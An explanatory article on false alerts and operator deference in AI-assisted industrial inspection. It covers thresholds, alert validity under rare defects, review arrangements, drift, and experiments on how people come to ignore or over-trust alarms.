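# Managing false alerts and operator deference in AI-assisted industrial inspection

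## How AI and operators share an inspection

Industrial inspection is the search for defects in products, parts and equipment, such as a solder joint that does not hold or a crack in a weld. In many factories, people now share this work with artificial intelligence (AI). A camera, X-ray machine or ultrasonic probe records each item, a trained model flags the records that may show a defect, and a human operator decides what to do about them.

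Operators usually share an inspection with AI because of the volume of data. The steel lid of a nuclear reactor has 60 to 80 openings for metal tubes, and inspectors use ultrasound to search the metal around them for cracks. According to EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025), an analyst reads the equivalent of four miles of data for one lid, of which only a quarter of an inch may deserve a closer look. A model can do most of that reading in minutes. How well the two work together depends on how often the model's alerts are false and how far the operator relies on its output instead of their own judgement.

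### One solder joint, from camera to record

After a machine has soldered the components onto a circuit board, an optical inspection system photographs the joints. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) describes how software then turns the images into measurements, such as how far a component has shifted or rotated, and compares each one with limits that a test engineer has set. Boards within the limits continue down the line, and the rest go to a manual inspection station, where an operator judges them.

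Many newer systems use a learned model instead of the fixed limits, or after them. The model gives each item a score that rises with the estimated chance of a defect. If the score is above a set threshold, the AI raises an alert, which is a signal that the item, or a region of it, may be defective. Otherwise it gives no signal. People choose the threshold, so a joint with the same score can produce an alert in one factory and none in another.

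Alerts also differ in how precisely they locate a suspicious signal. A 2022 technical brief on ultrasonic inspection from EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, describes two kinds. The simpler kind marks a stretch of data, and the operator has to find what triggered the alert. The other draws a box around the signal itself, so the operator doesn't have to search for it, but this kind requires more finely labelled training data.

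The operator examines the joint and records whether to pass, repair or scrap it. Some production lines keep much of this history. *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (2023) uses a public dataset of six million pins from a real production line. The dataset includes the inspection machine's label for each pin. When the machine found a defect, an operator labeled the pin "Good" or "Bad". A second operator then examined the bad pins under a microscope and marked any that were sound as "False Scrap". In *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) propose that the system also store the time and, ideally, the model's confidence.

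At this stage, such a record misses any defect in the pins that the machine passed, because no operator looked at them. The verdicts it does contain may also be used in ways the operator doesn't expect. *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (2023) describes a system at the CMS particle detector in which a model screens images of silicon sensors, and the inspector's verdicts are used both to monitor the model and to continue training it. An inspector who accepts a false alert there feeds the error back into the model.

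### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

An item is either defective or sound, and the AI either raises an alert or does not, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | The item has a defect | The item is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | True alert | False alert, or false call |
| No alert | Miss | Correct silence |

These outcomes describe the AI alone. An escape is a defect that gets through the whole inspection, including the operator's review. A miss becomes an escape only if nobody else finds the defect. A true alert can also become an escape if the operator dismisses it.

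A tool's false-alert rate depends heavily on the definition of a false alert. The table counts an alert on any region without a defect as false, even if it was sensible to raise it. EPRI uses a narrower definition. When it tried its model during a scheduled inspection at a US plant, the analysts traced the cause of every flag. About 56% came from the weld boundary or from mechanical marks on the tube, and about 13% had no cause in the metal that anyone could identify. EPRI counts only the 13% as false calls, because an expert has to examine the weld and mechanical signals before ruling out a flaw.

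Several rates follow from the four outcomes and from what the operator does next.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Prevalence | The share of inspected items that are defective |
| False-alert rate | The share of sound items that the AI flags |
| Alert validity | The share of alerts that are true (statisticians call it positive predictive value, or precision) |
| Flag rate | The share of all inspected items or data that the AI flags |
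| Detection rate | The share of real defects found, either by the AI alone or by the AI and operator together |
| Response rate | The share of alerts that an operator examines or acts on within the time allowed |
| Confirmation rate | The share of alerts that the operator judges to be real defects |
| Agreement rate | The share of cases in which the operator's final decision matches the AI's output |

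People often confuse the false-alert rate with alert validity, the share of alerts that are correct. In the circuit-board data that Pfab and Rothering studied, about 99% of the flagged cases were false calls, so alert validity was near 1%. The 99% figure is not the false-alert rate, which is the share of sound joints that were flagged and so also depends on how many passed without an alert. When defects are rare, a low false-alert rate can go with very poor validity.

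To calculate a detection rate, you need to know how many defects were present, but in ordinary production that number is unknown. One way around this is to plant known defects, real or simulated, in the work to test the AI, the operator or both.

### Three ways to divide the work

Radiology has a more developed classification of these arrangements than industry does. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (Kocak and Cuocolo, 2026) outlines eight, from a human reader working alone to a fully autonomous system. Three apply in factories with little change. The AI can filter the cases, mark them while the human reads, or check them after the human has finished. The choice among these three determines which of the AI's errors the operator has a chance to correct.

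In flagged-only review, the operator sees only what the AI flags. EPRI designed its weld and vessel-head tool for this kind of review. In the field trial, the model flagged about 2% of the data from 78 openings, which cut the material for review from 4.4 miles to 463 feet. The flagged data contained all the relevant signals. The operator can catch a false alert by examining it and finding nothing wrong, but can't catch a miss, because the operator never sees the unflagged data. EPRI's proposed qualification exam is therefore failed, before the human candidate begins, if the model leaves even one flawed region unflagged.

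Electronics plants often end up with flagged-only review by adding a second filter. EU-OSHA's *Artificial Intelligence-Based System for Product Inspection in Manufacturing (ID3)* describes a German plant that X-rays solder points. When the X-ray test finds an error, a model estimates whether the error is real. Probable errors go to a worker at a separate station, who confirms or dismisses them. Probable false positives get no manual test, so if the model misclassifies a real error as a false positive, the faulty part continues down the line even though the X-ray test caught it. Pfab and Rothering call the same event on a circuit-board line a "slip".

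A plant can reduce this blind spot by showing the operator some of the images the AI passed. The CMS team adds 10% of the normal images to the ones its model has selected. The team's second reason for doing this is that an inspector who saw only preselected images would have a "natural tendency" to approve them all as anomalous.

The inspection of injectable medicines uses a stricter division. *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025) sets out good practice for automated camera systems, with or without AI. The machine accepts or rejects each container, and a manufacturer may add a "grey channel" for unclear results. From there, a container with air bubbles, which a camera cannot tell from particles, can rest and go through the machine again, while one with a small scratch may go to a person. Rejected containers should not be inspected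 again, so acceptable product rejected by a false alert is lost. *Amgen's Deep Learning Approach To Vial Inspection* (Bioprocess Online, 2025) cites estimates that conventional systems reject up to 20% of acceptable product, and sometimes more, because glare resembles a crack or a bubble resembles a particle. People also inspect a random sample of the accepted containers from every batch, which gives them a chance to find defects the machine missed.

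In full review with marks, the operator has all the data, with the AI's alerts marked on it. The operator can dismiss false alerts and can also find defects the AI did not mark, but only by still looking at the unmarked data. The Ringhals nuclear plant in Sweden used EPRI's model to screen data before its analysts did in two consecutive outages in 2025. EPRI Journal reports that the analysts began by rechecking 100% of the data because they did not trust the model. Within several days they were confident that it was missing nothing, and in the second outage the plant used it fully from the start. The account mentions no missed flaw, and the model had already found every known flaw in blind test samples, so the analysts' confidence may well have been justified. Still, their practice moved a long way towards flagged-only review within days.

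In the third arrangement, the AI provides a second check. The operator inspects first, without seeing any alerts, and the AI then inspects the same items. Because the operator searches unaided, they can still catch defects that the AI misses. When the AI flags something that the operator passed, the operator or a colleague looks again, which exposes false alerts and gives them a chance to correct human oversights. A defect gets through if both the operator and the AI miss it, or if the operator finds it but then dismisses it because the AI raised no alert.

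EPRI (2025) says that utilities can use its tool in this backup role after training, without formal qualification. An earlier test gives some reason to expect a benefit. It used old records from a US plant where inspectors had overlooked or misjudged crack signals through several successive examinations. EPRI's model flagged 13% of the data, including every flawed region. However, a second check saves no labour on the first inspection.

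### Compliance, reliance and deference

Compliance is taking the action an alert calls for, and reliance is treating the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. An analyst who studies every region the AI flags and skips all the others is high on both. One who studies the whole record with equal care, flagged or not, is complying with the alerts without relying on their absence.

Whether an operator has complied with an alert depends on the action the alert is meant to prompt. An operator who checks a flagged joint, finds it sound and passes it has fully complied if the alert means "inspect this joint", but has refused to comply if it means "scrap this part".

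Operators defer to the AI when they adopt its output in place of their own judgement. They may scrap a flagged part without examining it, or pass an unflagged part because it has no flag. An operator who checks carefully will also agree with a good system most of the time, so agreement alone does not prove deference. Deference is not always a fault. Operators defer too much when they accept errors that a proper check would have caught, and too little when they overrule an AI that is more accurate than they are on that kind of defect.

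Who decides whether to rely on the AI when it does not flag a record depends on the review arrangement. In flagged-only review, the organisation has already chosen to rely on it, and operators cannot undo that choice by being more vigilant. In full review with marks, the operator decides again for each record.

### Two failures that pull against each other

Operators who have seen many false alerts may dismiss a true one, while those used to a good system may stop checking it. Kocak and Cuocolo call the corresponding tendencies in radiologists algorithmic aversion (ignoring AI output out of mistrust or bad experience) and automation bias (accepting it even when it is wrong). Either tendency can let through a defect that the operator and AI together should have caught.

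Efforts to stop operators from dismissing the AI's alerts can make them rely on it too much, and vice versa. If a plant raises the alert threshold because operators have begun to dismiss alerts, there are fewer false alerts, and the remaining alerts deserve more attention. But the AI also misses more faint defects, while operators, who see a larger share of its alerts confirmed, have more reason to trust it when it raises none. Lowering the threshold brings back the false alerts and the dismissals. Instructions to operators create a similar problem. Telling them to take every alert seriously encourages some to stop judging for themselves, while warning them that the AI makes mistakes gives others a reason to ignore it. Even a model that makes fewer errors of both kinds gives operators less practice at catching the remaining errors.

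An organisation can influence the balance through its choice of threshold, arrangement and share of unflagged items that operators see, rather than leaving it to whoever is on shift. It can also change the number of alerts quickly. Before the inspection at its US trial site began, EPRI's team noticed that a harmless condition at the tube ends kept triggering flags, retrained the model on three files from the previous outage, and cut the flag rate from about 5% to 2% with no loss of detection on benchmark data. The verdicts that operators enter against each alert also provide evidence of how they respond to the AI.

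Medicines regulators have begun to treat the operator's part in this way. PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, addresses it in the July 2025 consultation draft of its *Annex 22*. If a manufacturer has tested a model less fully because the model informs a human decision, the manufacturer should monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Most industry targets are narrower. Pfab and Rothering, for example, require their circuit-board model to remove at least 40% of the false calls while letting through at most 1% of the real defects. Those figures constrain only the model. A target for the model and operators together would also have to cover how many of the remaining alerts the operators examine and how many defects are found in total.

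## Why most alerts can be false when defects are rare

A model that separates defective parts from sound ones very well can still raise ten false alerts for every true one, because sound parts far outnumber defective ones. If 1 part in 200 is defective and the model wrongly flags 5% of sound parts, it raises about ten false alerts for every true one, even if it catches every defect. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made the same point about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate gives mostly false warnings.

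### Scores, thresholds and d′

Signal detection theory, which radar engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, describes how a person or a machine picks a signal out of noise. Suppose a model scores thousands of sound solder joints for signs of a defect. Most score low, but some score higher because of a shadow or a harmless speck, so a graph of the scores has a hump on the left with a tail to the right. The scores of defective joints form a second hump further right, which overlaps the first because some defects are faint and some sound joints look odd.

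Statisticians measure the distance between the centres of the two humps in standard deviations, the usual measure of a hump's width, and call it d′ ("d-prime"). At a d′ of 0 the humps coincide and the score is useless. At a d′ above 3 they overlap only at the edges. The threshold is a vertical line through this picture, and everything to its right gets an alert. If both humps are normal curves of the same width, two formulas give the AI's rates:

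false-alert rate = 1 − Φ(t)

detection rate = Φ(d′ − t)

Here t is the threshold, measured in standard deviations above the centre of the sound hump, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. With a d′ of 3.29 and a threshold halfway between the centres (t = 1.645), the AI flags 5% of sound joints and misses 5% of defective ones. Moving the threshold reduces one error rate and increases the other. To reduce both, the plant needs a larger d′, for instance from sharper images or a better-trained model.

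Real scores are less tidy than the normal curves. On circuit boards, according to *Defect-Intent Ambiguity Addressing for Training-Free Deterministic PCB Defect Localization*, true defects are sparse while harmless variation in lighting and board placement is common, which can stretch the tail of the sound hump. The defective hump may not have a simple shape either, because it mixes many kinds of defect, each with its own distribution, as Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*. The normal curves are still good enough to show where the false alerts come from.

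### Ten thousand parts

Suppose a model with a d′ of 3.29 inspects 10,000 parts, of which 50 (0.5%) are defective. This defect rate is realistic. Wheat and colleagues say that defect rates in mass production can easily fall below 1%, and list a public dataset of 1.18 million parts from a Bosch production line with a rate of 0.6%. Defects should be scarcest at the end of a line, because earlier checks have already removed many of them.

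| | Loose threshold (t = 1.645) | Strict threshold (t = 2.326) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate of the AI | 95% | 83% |
| False-alert rate | 5% | 1% |
| True alerts | about 48 | about 42 |
| Misses | about 2 | about 8 |
| False alerts | about 498 | about 100 |
| Flag rate | 5.5% | 1.4% |
| Alert validity | 9% | 29% |

Bayes' rule gives the validity without any counting of parts. Write p for prevalence, D for the AI's detection rate and F for its false-alert rate:

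validity = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

The numerator is the share of all parts that are both defective and flagged, and the denominator is the share of all parts that are flagged. At the loose threshold, the numerator is 0.005 × 0.95 = 0.00475. False alerts make up another 0.995 × 0.05 = 0.04975 of all parts, which brings the denominator to 0.0545. Validity is therefore 0.00475 / 0.0545, or about 9%.

The same rule is easier to use as a ratio:

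true alerts / false alerts = p / (1 − p) × D / F

Before the AI inspects a part, the odds of a defect are 1 to 199. An alert at the loose threshold is strong evidence of a defect, multiplying those odds by 95/5 = 19, but it raises them only to about 1 to 10. An alert at the strict threshold multiplies the original odds by 83, raising them to about 1 to 2.4.

Better detection barely raises validity here. If the AI found all 50 defects and still flagged 5% of sound parts, validity would stay at about 9%. The false-alert rate has to fall, and without a better model that means missing more defects. For half of the alerts to be true, D must be 199 times F. This model reaches that ratio at a threshold of about 2.68, where it flags only 0.37% of sound parts but misses 13 or 14 of the 50 defects.

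The AUROC, a common measure of model quality, does not measure any of this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen defective item scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. The model in the example has an AUROC of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1, at both thresholds. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) describes a detector with an average AUROC of 0.974 on images from real production. At a threshold that flagged 6.8% of sound images, it found 71% of the small point defects. When Deng repeated the test with three different splits of the data, the AUROC varied by about 0.006, while the detection rate ranged from 46% to 88%.

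### Circuit boards, welds and cooker hoods

Some of the most detailed public figures come from a single Siemens circuit-board line in Bavaria. *Data of automated optical inspection of surface-mounted technology electronic production* (Pfab, Eichler and colleagues, 2024) records every solder spot that the line's optical inspection machine flagged over 132 days, before any AI filtering. Operators judged 4,622 of the 440,274 flagged spots to be real defects, or about 35 of 3,300 on an average day. The 99% figure for false calls in the previous section comes from this dataset. The share of flagged spots judged to be real defects ranged from about 0.3% to 2.7% across the line's five inspection configurations.

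These figures depend on the operators' verdicts. Only one person judged each spot, and nobody knows how often those verdicts were wrong. If operators had mistakenly dismissed 1% of the spots they called sound, the true number of defects would be nearly twice as high, but validity would still be only about 2%.

Siemens' *Using AOI false call reduction software increases first pass yield* reports false calls by board rather than by solder spot. At the company's factory in Rastatt, 40% of boards failed the first inspection, and 97.5% of those failures were false calls. So about 1% of all boards had a confirmed defect, while 39% were sound boards with an alert. The case study advertises Siemens' own filtering software, so the company had a reason to choose a factory with many false calls. Still, a machine that rarely errs on any one joint can produce a rate like this. If a board has 500 joints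 and the machine falsely flags each with an independent probability of 0.1%, then 39% of sound boards get at least one false alert. A false-alert rate therefore means little without its unit, such as a joint, a board or a metre of weld.

The unit matters even more in ultrasonic inspection, where a weld has no natural division into items. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* (Elen, Prowant and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of Box, a commercial AI for this work, by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, for the US nuclear regulator. Box is made by the Finnish company Trueflaw, which also developed the Ringhals system with EPRI, according to ASNT. PNNL scanned mock-up pipe joints between two different metals, most of them with artificially grown fatigue cracks and a few with machined notches. A senior ultrasonic inspector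 then compared every indication from Box with the known flaws.

Box detected 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies 40 flaws in total. Its precision, or alert validity, was 0.44, so about 56% of its indications were false (about 47 false and 37 correct). The detection rate is uncertain because there were so few flaws, with 95% bounds of 81% and 99%.

The slides also give a "false call probability" of 44%. It happens to match the precision, but it measures something else. Meyer and Holmes (2022), in *Guidance for Performing Probability of Detection Analysis for Nuclear Power Component Inspections*, set out how PNNL had calculated this quantity in an earlier international test. Analysts divide the flaw-free weld into units about as long as an average flaw, in that case 25 mm, and work out the chance of a false call in one unit:

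false call probability = 1 − exp(−λL)

where λ is the number of false calls per millimetre of flaw-free weld and L is the length of a unit. In one of their examples, an inspection found 12 flaws and made one false call in about 2,470 mm of sound weld. The false call probability was 1%, although 1 call in 13, or 8%, was false. With units of 100 mm, the same inspection would have a false call probability of 4%. The Box slides don't state a unit length, so the 44% is hard to compare with figures from other tests. It certainly doesn't mean that 44% of the indications were false.

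Precision would probably be even lower than 0.44 in a plant. Mock-ups contain many flaws so that a test can produce enough detections to count. If flaws were a hundred times rarer per metre of weld, and Box made false calls just as often, fewer than 1 indication in 100 would be a real flaw. The grading also left out repeated indications of the same flaw and indications of zero size. In one sample file, only two of the six indications were scored, both as detections, but an analyst at a plant might still have to look at the other four.

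A newer version of Box then found every flaw in the test but made more false calls. Elen's *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*, a later poster, confirms both results. A looser threshold would produce them, but so could retraining. Neither document gives the number of false calls for the newer version, so there's no way to tell whether that version separates flaws better or simply flags more. The laboratory was still evaluating an AI tool for screening ultrasonic data in June 2026, according to PNNL (2026).

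Whether an alert counts as true also depends on how closely it must match the defect. Deng checked whether the image regions that triggered alerts overlapped the marked defects, and 230 of 378 did. Deng also compared these regions with defect positions from other images. The overlap was about as high in eight of the nine combinations of detector and imaging method. For the detector with the AUROC of 0.974, it was 68.7% with the defect in the same image and 68.0% with defects from other images. Many defects lay in similar places, so a detector that reacted to that part of every image would have scored well. An operator who follows such an alert may find a defect, but the alert gives little evidence of where it is.

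*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty at a Turkish cooker-hood factory, using the more familiar measure of accuracy. A robot arm moves a camera over each hood, and a model marks suspicious regions on the operator's screen. The model was about 85% accurate, and most of its errors were false alerts on white hoods, where backlit button icons resembled surface defects. The team accepted this accuracy for the pilot because the operator checks every flagged region. Despite the false alerts, the whole cell, which included a second robot for functional tests, cut the time for a quality check from 82 to 61 seconds per hood and the number of operators at the final station from three to one.

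But accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor guide to validity when defects are rare. In the 10,000-part example, a model that never raised an alert would be 99.5% accurate. Pfab and Rothering included such a model in their experiment on the circuit-board data. It classified everything as a false call and found no defects, yet its accuracy was 99.2%, higher than that of all but one of the trained models in that comparison. The cooker-hood study doesn't report how many hoods were defective. If 1 in 200 were, and all the errors were false alerts, 85% accuracy would mean a validity of about 3%.

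### Why designers choose loose thresholds

A threshold that makes nine alerts in ten false can still be the right one. Suppose a part has a probability q of being defective. If the AI stays silent, the expected cost is q times the cost of a miss. If it raises an alert, the expected cost is (1 − q) times the cost of a false alert. The alert is the cheaper choice when

q > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

where C_M is the extra cost of missing a defect rather than catching it, and C_F is the extra cost of a false alert compared with correct silence. If a miss costs 199 times as much as a false alert, the AI should flag every part with more than 1 chance in 200 of being defective. Most of those parts will be sound.

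To turn this rule into a threshold on the score, a designer compares the heights of the two humps once each has the same area. The AI should raise an alert where the defective hump is at least β times as high as the sound one, with

β = (1 − p) / p × C_F / C_M

For two normal curves of equal width, that point lies at t = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′. Rarer defects and costlier false alerts push the threshold up, while costlier misses pull it down. These are the best settings for the 10,000-part example:

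| Cost of a miss, in false alerts | AI's detection rate | False-alert rate | Alert validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.06% | 82% |
| 21 | 83% | 1% | 29% |
| 199 | 95% | 5% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 12% | 4% |

A designer who treated misses and false alerts as equally bad would get excellent validity but miss about half of the defects. The loose and strict thresholds from the example are each the best choice at one particular ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alert. The loose threshold finds just under six more defects than the strict one and raises 398 more false alerts, so a plant choosing between the two would break even at a ratio of about 68. If checking a flagged part costs 50 cents, the loose threshold is the better of the two once a miss costs more than about $34.

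In electronics, a miss usually costs far more than a manual check. Pfab and Rothering explain that a defective board disrupts later production steps, while a false call only sends a sound board to a manual station. They suggest that plants wouldn't configure their inspection machines so conservatively if false calls cost more than misses. Which error deserves priority also depends on what happens after the AI inspection. Wheat and colleagues describe a line where a second inspection catches the misses but every false alert leads directly to waste, so reducing false alerts should come first. If products leave the system as soon as they pass the AI, reducing misses should come first. The type of defect can outweigh both considerations, because missing dangerous bacteria in food may put a customer in hospital, while missing a paint bubble may only annoy one.

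Designers also have less defensible reasons to prefer a loose threshold. An escape can lead to a complaint with a date and a part number, while the time spent on false alerts is spread over thousands of short checks. In *Reducing False Rejects Without Adding Line Complexity*, Yadav (2026) says that false rejects rarely appear on dashboards the way escapes do. Yadav works for SwitchOn, a company that sells AI inspection, but the observation is plausible. Tests can also encourage loose thresholds. A model fails EPRI's proposed exam if it leaves one flaw unflagged, so its developer has good reason to accept extra false calls.

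The cost rule also assumes that operators examine the 500th false alert as carefully as the first. Operators who see mostly false alerts may become less careful, and then the threshold that is best under the rule can let more defects through than a stricter one that raises fewer alerts.

### When validity changes and the model does not

A plant usually sets its alert threshold using a sample of past parts. Deng calculates how many parts are needed to be confident that the false-alert rate is below a given limit. Suppose an engineer sets the threshold at the highest score among m sound parts. The long-run false-alert rate can exceed 1% only if none of those parts came from the top 1% of scores for sound parts, which has a probability of 0.99^m. That probability first drops below 5% at 299 parts, so the engineer needs at least that many to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1%.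 With 150 parts, the lowest limit the engineer can set with the same confidence is 1.98%. These limits hold only while sound parts keep producing the same distribution of scores.

A change in lighting can break that condition. Suppose a new lamp raises every score in the example, for sound and defective parts alike, by half a standard deviation. The two score distributions are still the same distance apart, so d′ remains 3.29, and the threshold is unchanged. But the false-alert rate at the loose threshold rises from 5% to almost 13%. The AI raises about 1,250 false alerts instead of 498, finds one or two more defects, and has a validity of about 4%.

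Muhamath (2026), in *ShiftSplit-AD*, reports a far more extreme case of this. A threshold that flagged 5% of images of defect-free bottles flagged 100% of them after Muhamath added random pixel noise. A modified score that filtered out broad changes across the image brought the rate back to 5%. However, the same filter made the model worse at separating defective items from sound ones on four other products, where the average AUROC on images without added noise fell from 0.989 to 0.913. The bottle result covers only one product and artificial noise, so it doesn't show how badly a fixed threshold usually fails.

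Changes in lighting can also change the distance between the humps. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) compares two versions of a detector on photographs of the same types of object under different lighting. One version lost up to 6.7 points of AUROC when the lighting changed, yet did slightly better on overexposed images than under regular light. Reflective parts seem especially difficult. Jones (2026), in *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, tested 19 detectors on such parts and found them less stable than published benchmark results suggest and highly sensitive to how the images were prepared. At the cooker-hood factory, glare and shadows from overhead lights degraded the model until the team added and repositioned lamps, retrained it on new images and fitted an anti-glare lens.

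A new material or product variant has a similar effect if the model mistakes its normal features for defects, as it did with the icons on the white hoods. If a plant switched from mostly black to mostly white hoods, validity would fall even if the model's performance on each colour stayed the same.

The Siemens line is a measured example of drift, although the cause is unknown. Pfab and Rothering trained models on the first half of the recording and picked two that, on average, met their targets in a test on data from the same period. They then ran both on the second half, split into five consecutive slices. From the first slice onwards, the models wrongly dismissed between 5% and 15% of the real defects, above the permitted 1%.

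The share of false calls removed before they reached the operators also varied, and for one model it fell from 78% in the fourth slice to about 42% in the fifth. If the mix of defects and false calls stayed at the recording's average, the share of the operators' alerts that were real defects fell from about 4% to below 2%. Tracking only the model's misses would not have revealed this change, because the model dismissed about 9% of the real defects in both slices.

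A change in prevalence can change validity even when the AI scores sound and defective parts exactly as before. Suppose the plant in the example fixes the main cause of its defects, and prevalence falls from 0.5% to 0.1%. The loose threshold now gives 9 or 10 true alerts and about 500 false ones, so validity drops from 9% to below 2%. The AI seems worse to the operators, although only the defect rate has changed. A bad batch with 2% defective parts raises validity to 28%, but it may arrive just after a long run of false alerts has taught the operators to expect alerts to be false.

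The best threshold also changes as defects become rarer. If prevalence falls to 0.1% and a miss still costs 199 times as much as a false alert, the threshold set by the cost rule gives a false-alert rate of 1.6% instead of 5% and a detection rate of 88% instead of 95%. A plant that keeps its old threshold will pay for more checks than the remaining defects justify.

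## When operators stop acting on alerts

False alerts cause unnecessary checks, and operators who keep finding nothing wrong may respond slowly to later alerts, including true ones, or ignore them. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Shlomo Breznitz's *Cry Wolf*, a 1984 book on the psychology of false alarms, treats it as a loss of credibility, in which people find the next warning harder to believe after a predicted danger doesn't arrive.

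Most of the evidence comes from laboratories and simulators rather than factories, and it is less uniform than the fable suggests.

### How the response weakens

Operators rarely know how many sound items a model passed, so they experience its alert validity rather than its false-alert rate. People can learn an alert system's validity quickly. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, gave participants 100 practice decisions with feedback on their mistakes. Afterwards, most could estimate the numbers of true and false alerts fairly accurately.

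People respond more slowly when few alerts are true. In a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues, summarised by Manzey and colleagues, participants responded quickly as long as at least 39% of the alerts were true, but much more slowly when only 25% were. A slow response may still be careful, since people who doubt an alert often check the evidence before acting. The delay matters little at a manual station where boards can wait, but more on a line where the part moves on after a few seconds.

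As validity (the share of alerts that are true) falls, operators also begin to leave alerts unanswered. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested alerts with validities of 25%, 50% and 75%. Most participants roughly matched their response rate to the validity, a pattern called probability matching. Only about 10% took an all-or-nothing approach, answering every alert at 75% validity or none at 25%.

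Operators who match their response rate to the share of alerts that are true, but can't tell true alerts from false ones, are choosing at random which to answer. Suppose 25 of 100 alerts are true, an unnecessary response costs one unit, and a miss costs 20. Answering every alert costs 75 units, one for each false alert. Answering a random quarter of them leaves about 19 true alerts unanswered and raises the total cost to about 394 units. Matching would be the wrong strategy even if both errors cost the same, because ignoring every alert would then cost less.

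Finally, some operators dismiss alerts by habit. This is hard to reverse because an operator who no longer examines alerts doesn't find out which ones were true, so the plant could halve its false alerts without the operator noticing.

A single false alert can weaken the response to the next one. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) put 80 drivers in a simulator and warned them three times that an emergency vehicle was approaching. For half of the drivers, the first warning was false. When the next warning was true, these drivers delayed the vehicle by an average of 8.45 seconds, compared with 1.58 seconds for drivers whose first warning was true. By the third warning, when both groups had received one true and one false warning, the difference had almost disappeared.

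A plant that introduces a new inspection model could see the same early loss of trust, but the recovery may take longer than it did for the drivers, who got a true warning right after the false one. If only 9% of alerts are true, there is a 39% chance that an operator's first ten alerts will all be false.

### Checking an alert, and having time to check it

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 students to find out when people ignore alerts. The students worked at a simulated chemical plant, where about six containers a minute passed a quality-control station. A red light meant a container was probably faulty, and a green light meant it was probably sound. The students had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass, while also doing arithmetic to order chemicals. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two.

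The alert system flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of sound ones throughout. The researchers varied alert validity by changing the share of faulty containers from 5% to 81%, which produced five groups with validities of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The experiments differed most clearly in the group with the lowest validity.

| Experiment | Students | Could they check an alert? | Other tasks | Usual response when 10% of alerts were true |
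|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No | One | Ignored it |
| 2 | 80 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | One | Checked it |
| 3 | 60 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | One | Checked it |
| 4 | 60 | Yes, by the same check as in experiment 2 | Two | Ignored it |

In the first experiment, students answered almost all alerts when 70% or 90% were valid, but only about 16% when 10% were valid. Of the 35 students whose alerts were at most 50% valid, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. Another 16 answered some and ignored the rest, often answering more than matching would predict. The other three answered nearly all.

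Ignoring the alerts was often the best way to earn points. Responding to a false alert carried the same penalty as missing a true one, and the students could not tell which alerts were true. When fewer than half the alerts were true, they would therefore make the fewest mistakes by ignoring them all, which also left more time for the arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect can thus be a reasonable response to the incentives, though the same behaviour would be dangerous if a miss had far worse consequences than a false alarm. Where operators cannot check an alert and a miss would be serious, Manzey and colleagues recommend binding instructions to respond to every alert.

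In the second experiment, students could open an image that showed whether a container was really faulty, but they could not do the arithmetic while checking. Unlike in the first experiment, no student ignored nearly all of the alerts, even at the lowest validity. Students in the 10% group checked almost every alert and made the right decision on 98% of them. The 70% group had better alerts but made the right decision on only 82%, partly because they more often sent containers for rework without checking.

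This care left students less time for the other task. In the three groups with the lowest validity, they completed about 61 chemical orders on average, compared with about 75 in the same groups of the first experiment. Students were also more willing to risk reworking a sound container than passing a faulty one, although the penalty was identical. At 90% validity, many accepted a one-in-ten chance of the first error, but at 10% validity they rarely accepted the same chance of the second.

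Competing work did more to bring back the cry-wolf effect than a longer check did. The third experiment made students inspect both temperature and pressure, which almost doubled the time a check took. Students in all groups checked slightly less often, but the overall pattern stayed the same, and only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of their alerts. In the fourth experiment, the check was as easy as in the second, but students had to operate a set of coolant valves as well as do the arithmetic. Students in the 10% validity group now ignored most alerts, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. At 30% validity, checking remained the most common response.

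Inspection usually resembles the last three experiments, because the operator can examine the joint or signal that triggered the alert. But operators may not have time to check every alert. The Siemens circuit-board line flagged an average of 3,300 solder spots a day, which would take more than seven hours to check at eight seconds each. The students could also be sure of the answer once they had checked, whereas an ultrasonic signal can remain ambiguous after a careful look. And the experiments used short sessions with students, so they don't show what happens after months of the same false alerts.

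People can also underuse an aid that seldom gives a false alert. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) asked 80 students to judge from the length of a bar whether a product was faulty. One aid was right 90% of the time and told good products from bad better than the students could alone, but they did not follow it enough. When they got feedback after every decision, they used this aid more, and the joint performance of student and aid improved. Other students relied on an aid that was worse at the task than they were, and feedback did not correct that.

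### Do false alerts damage reliance too?

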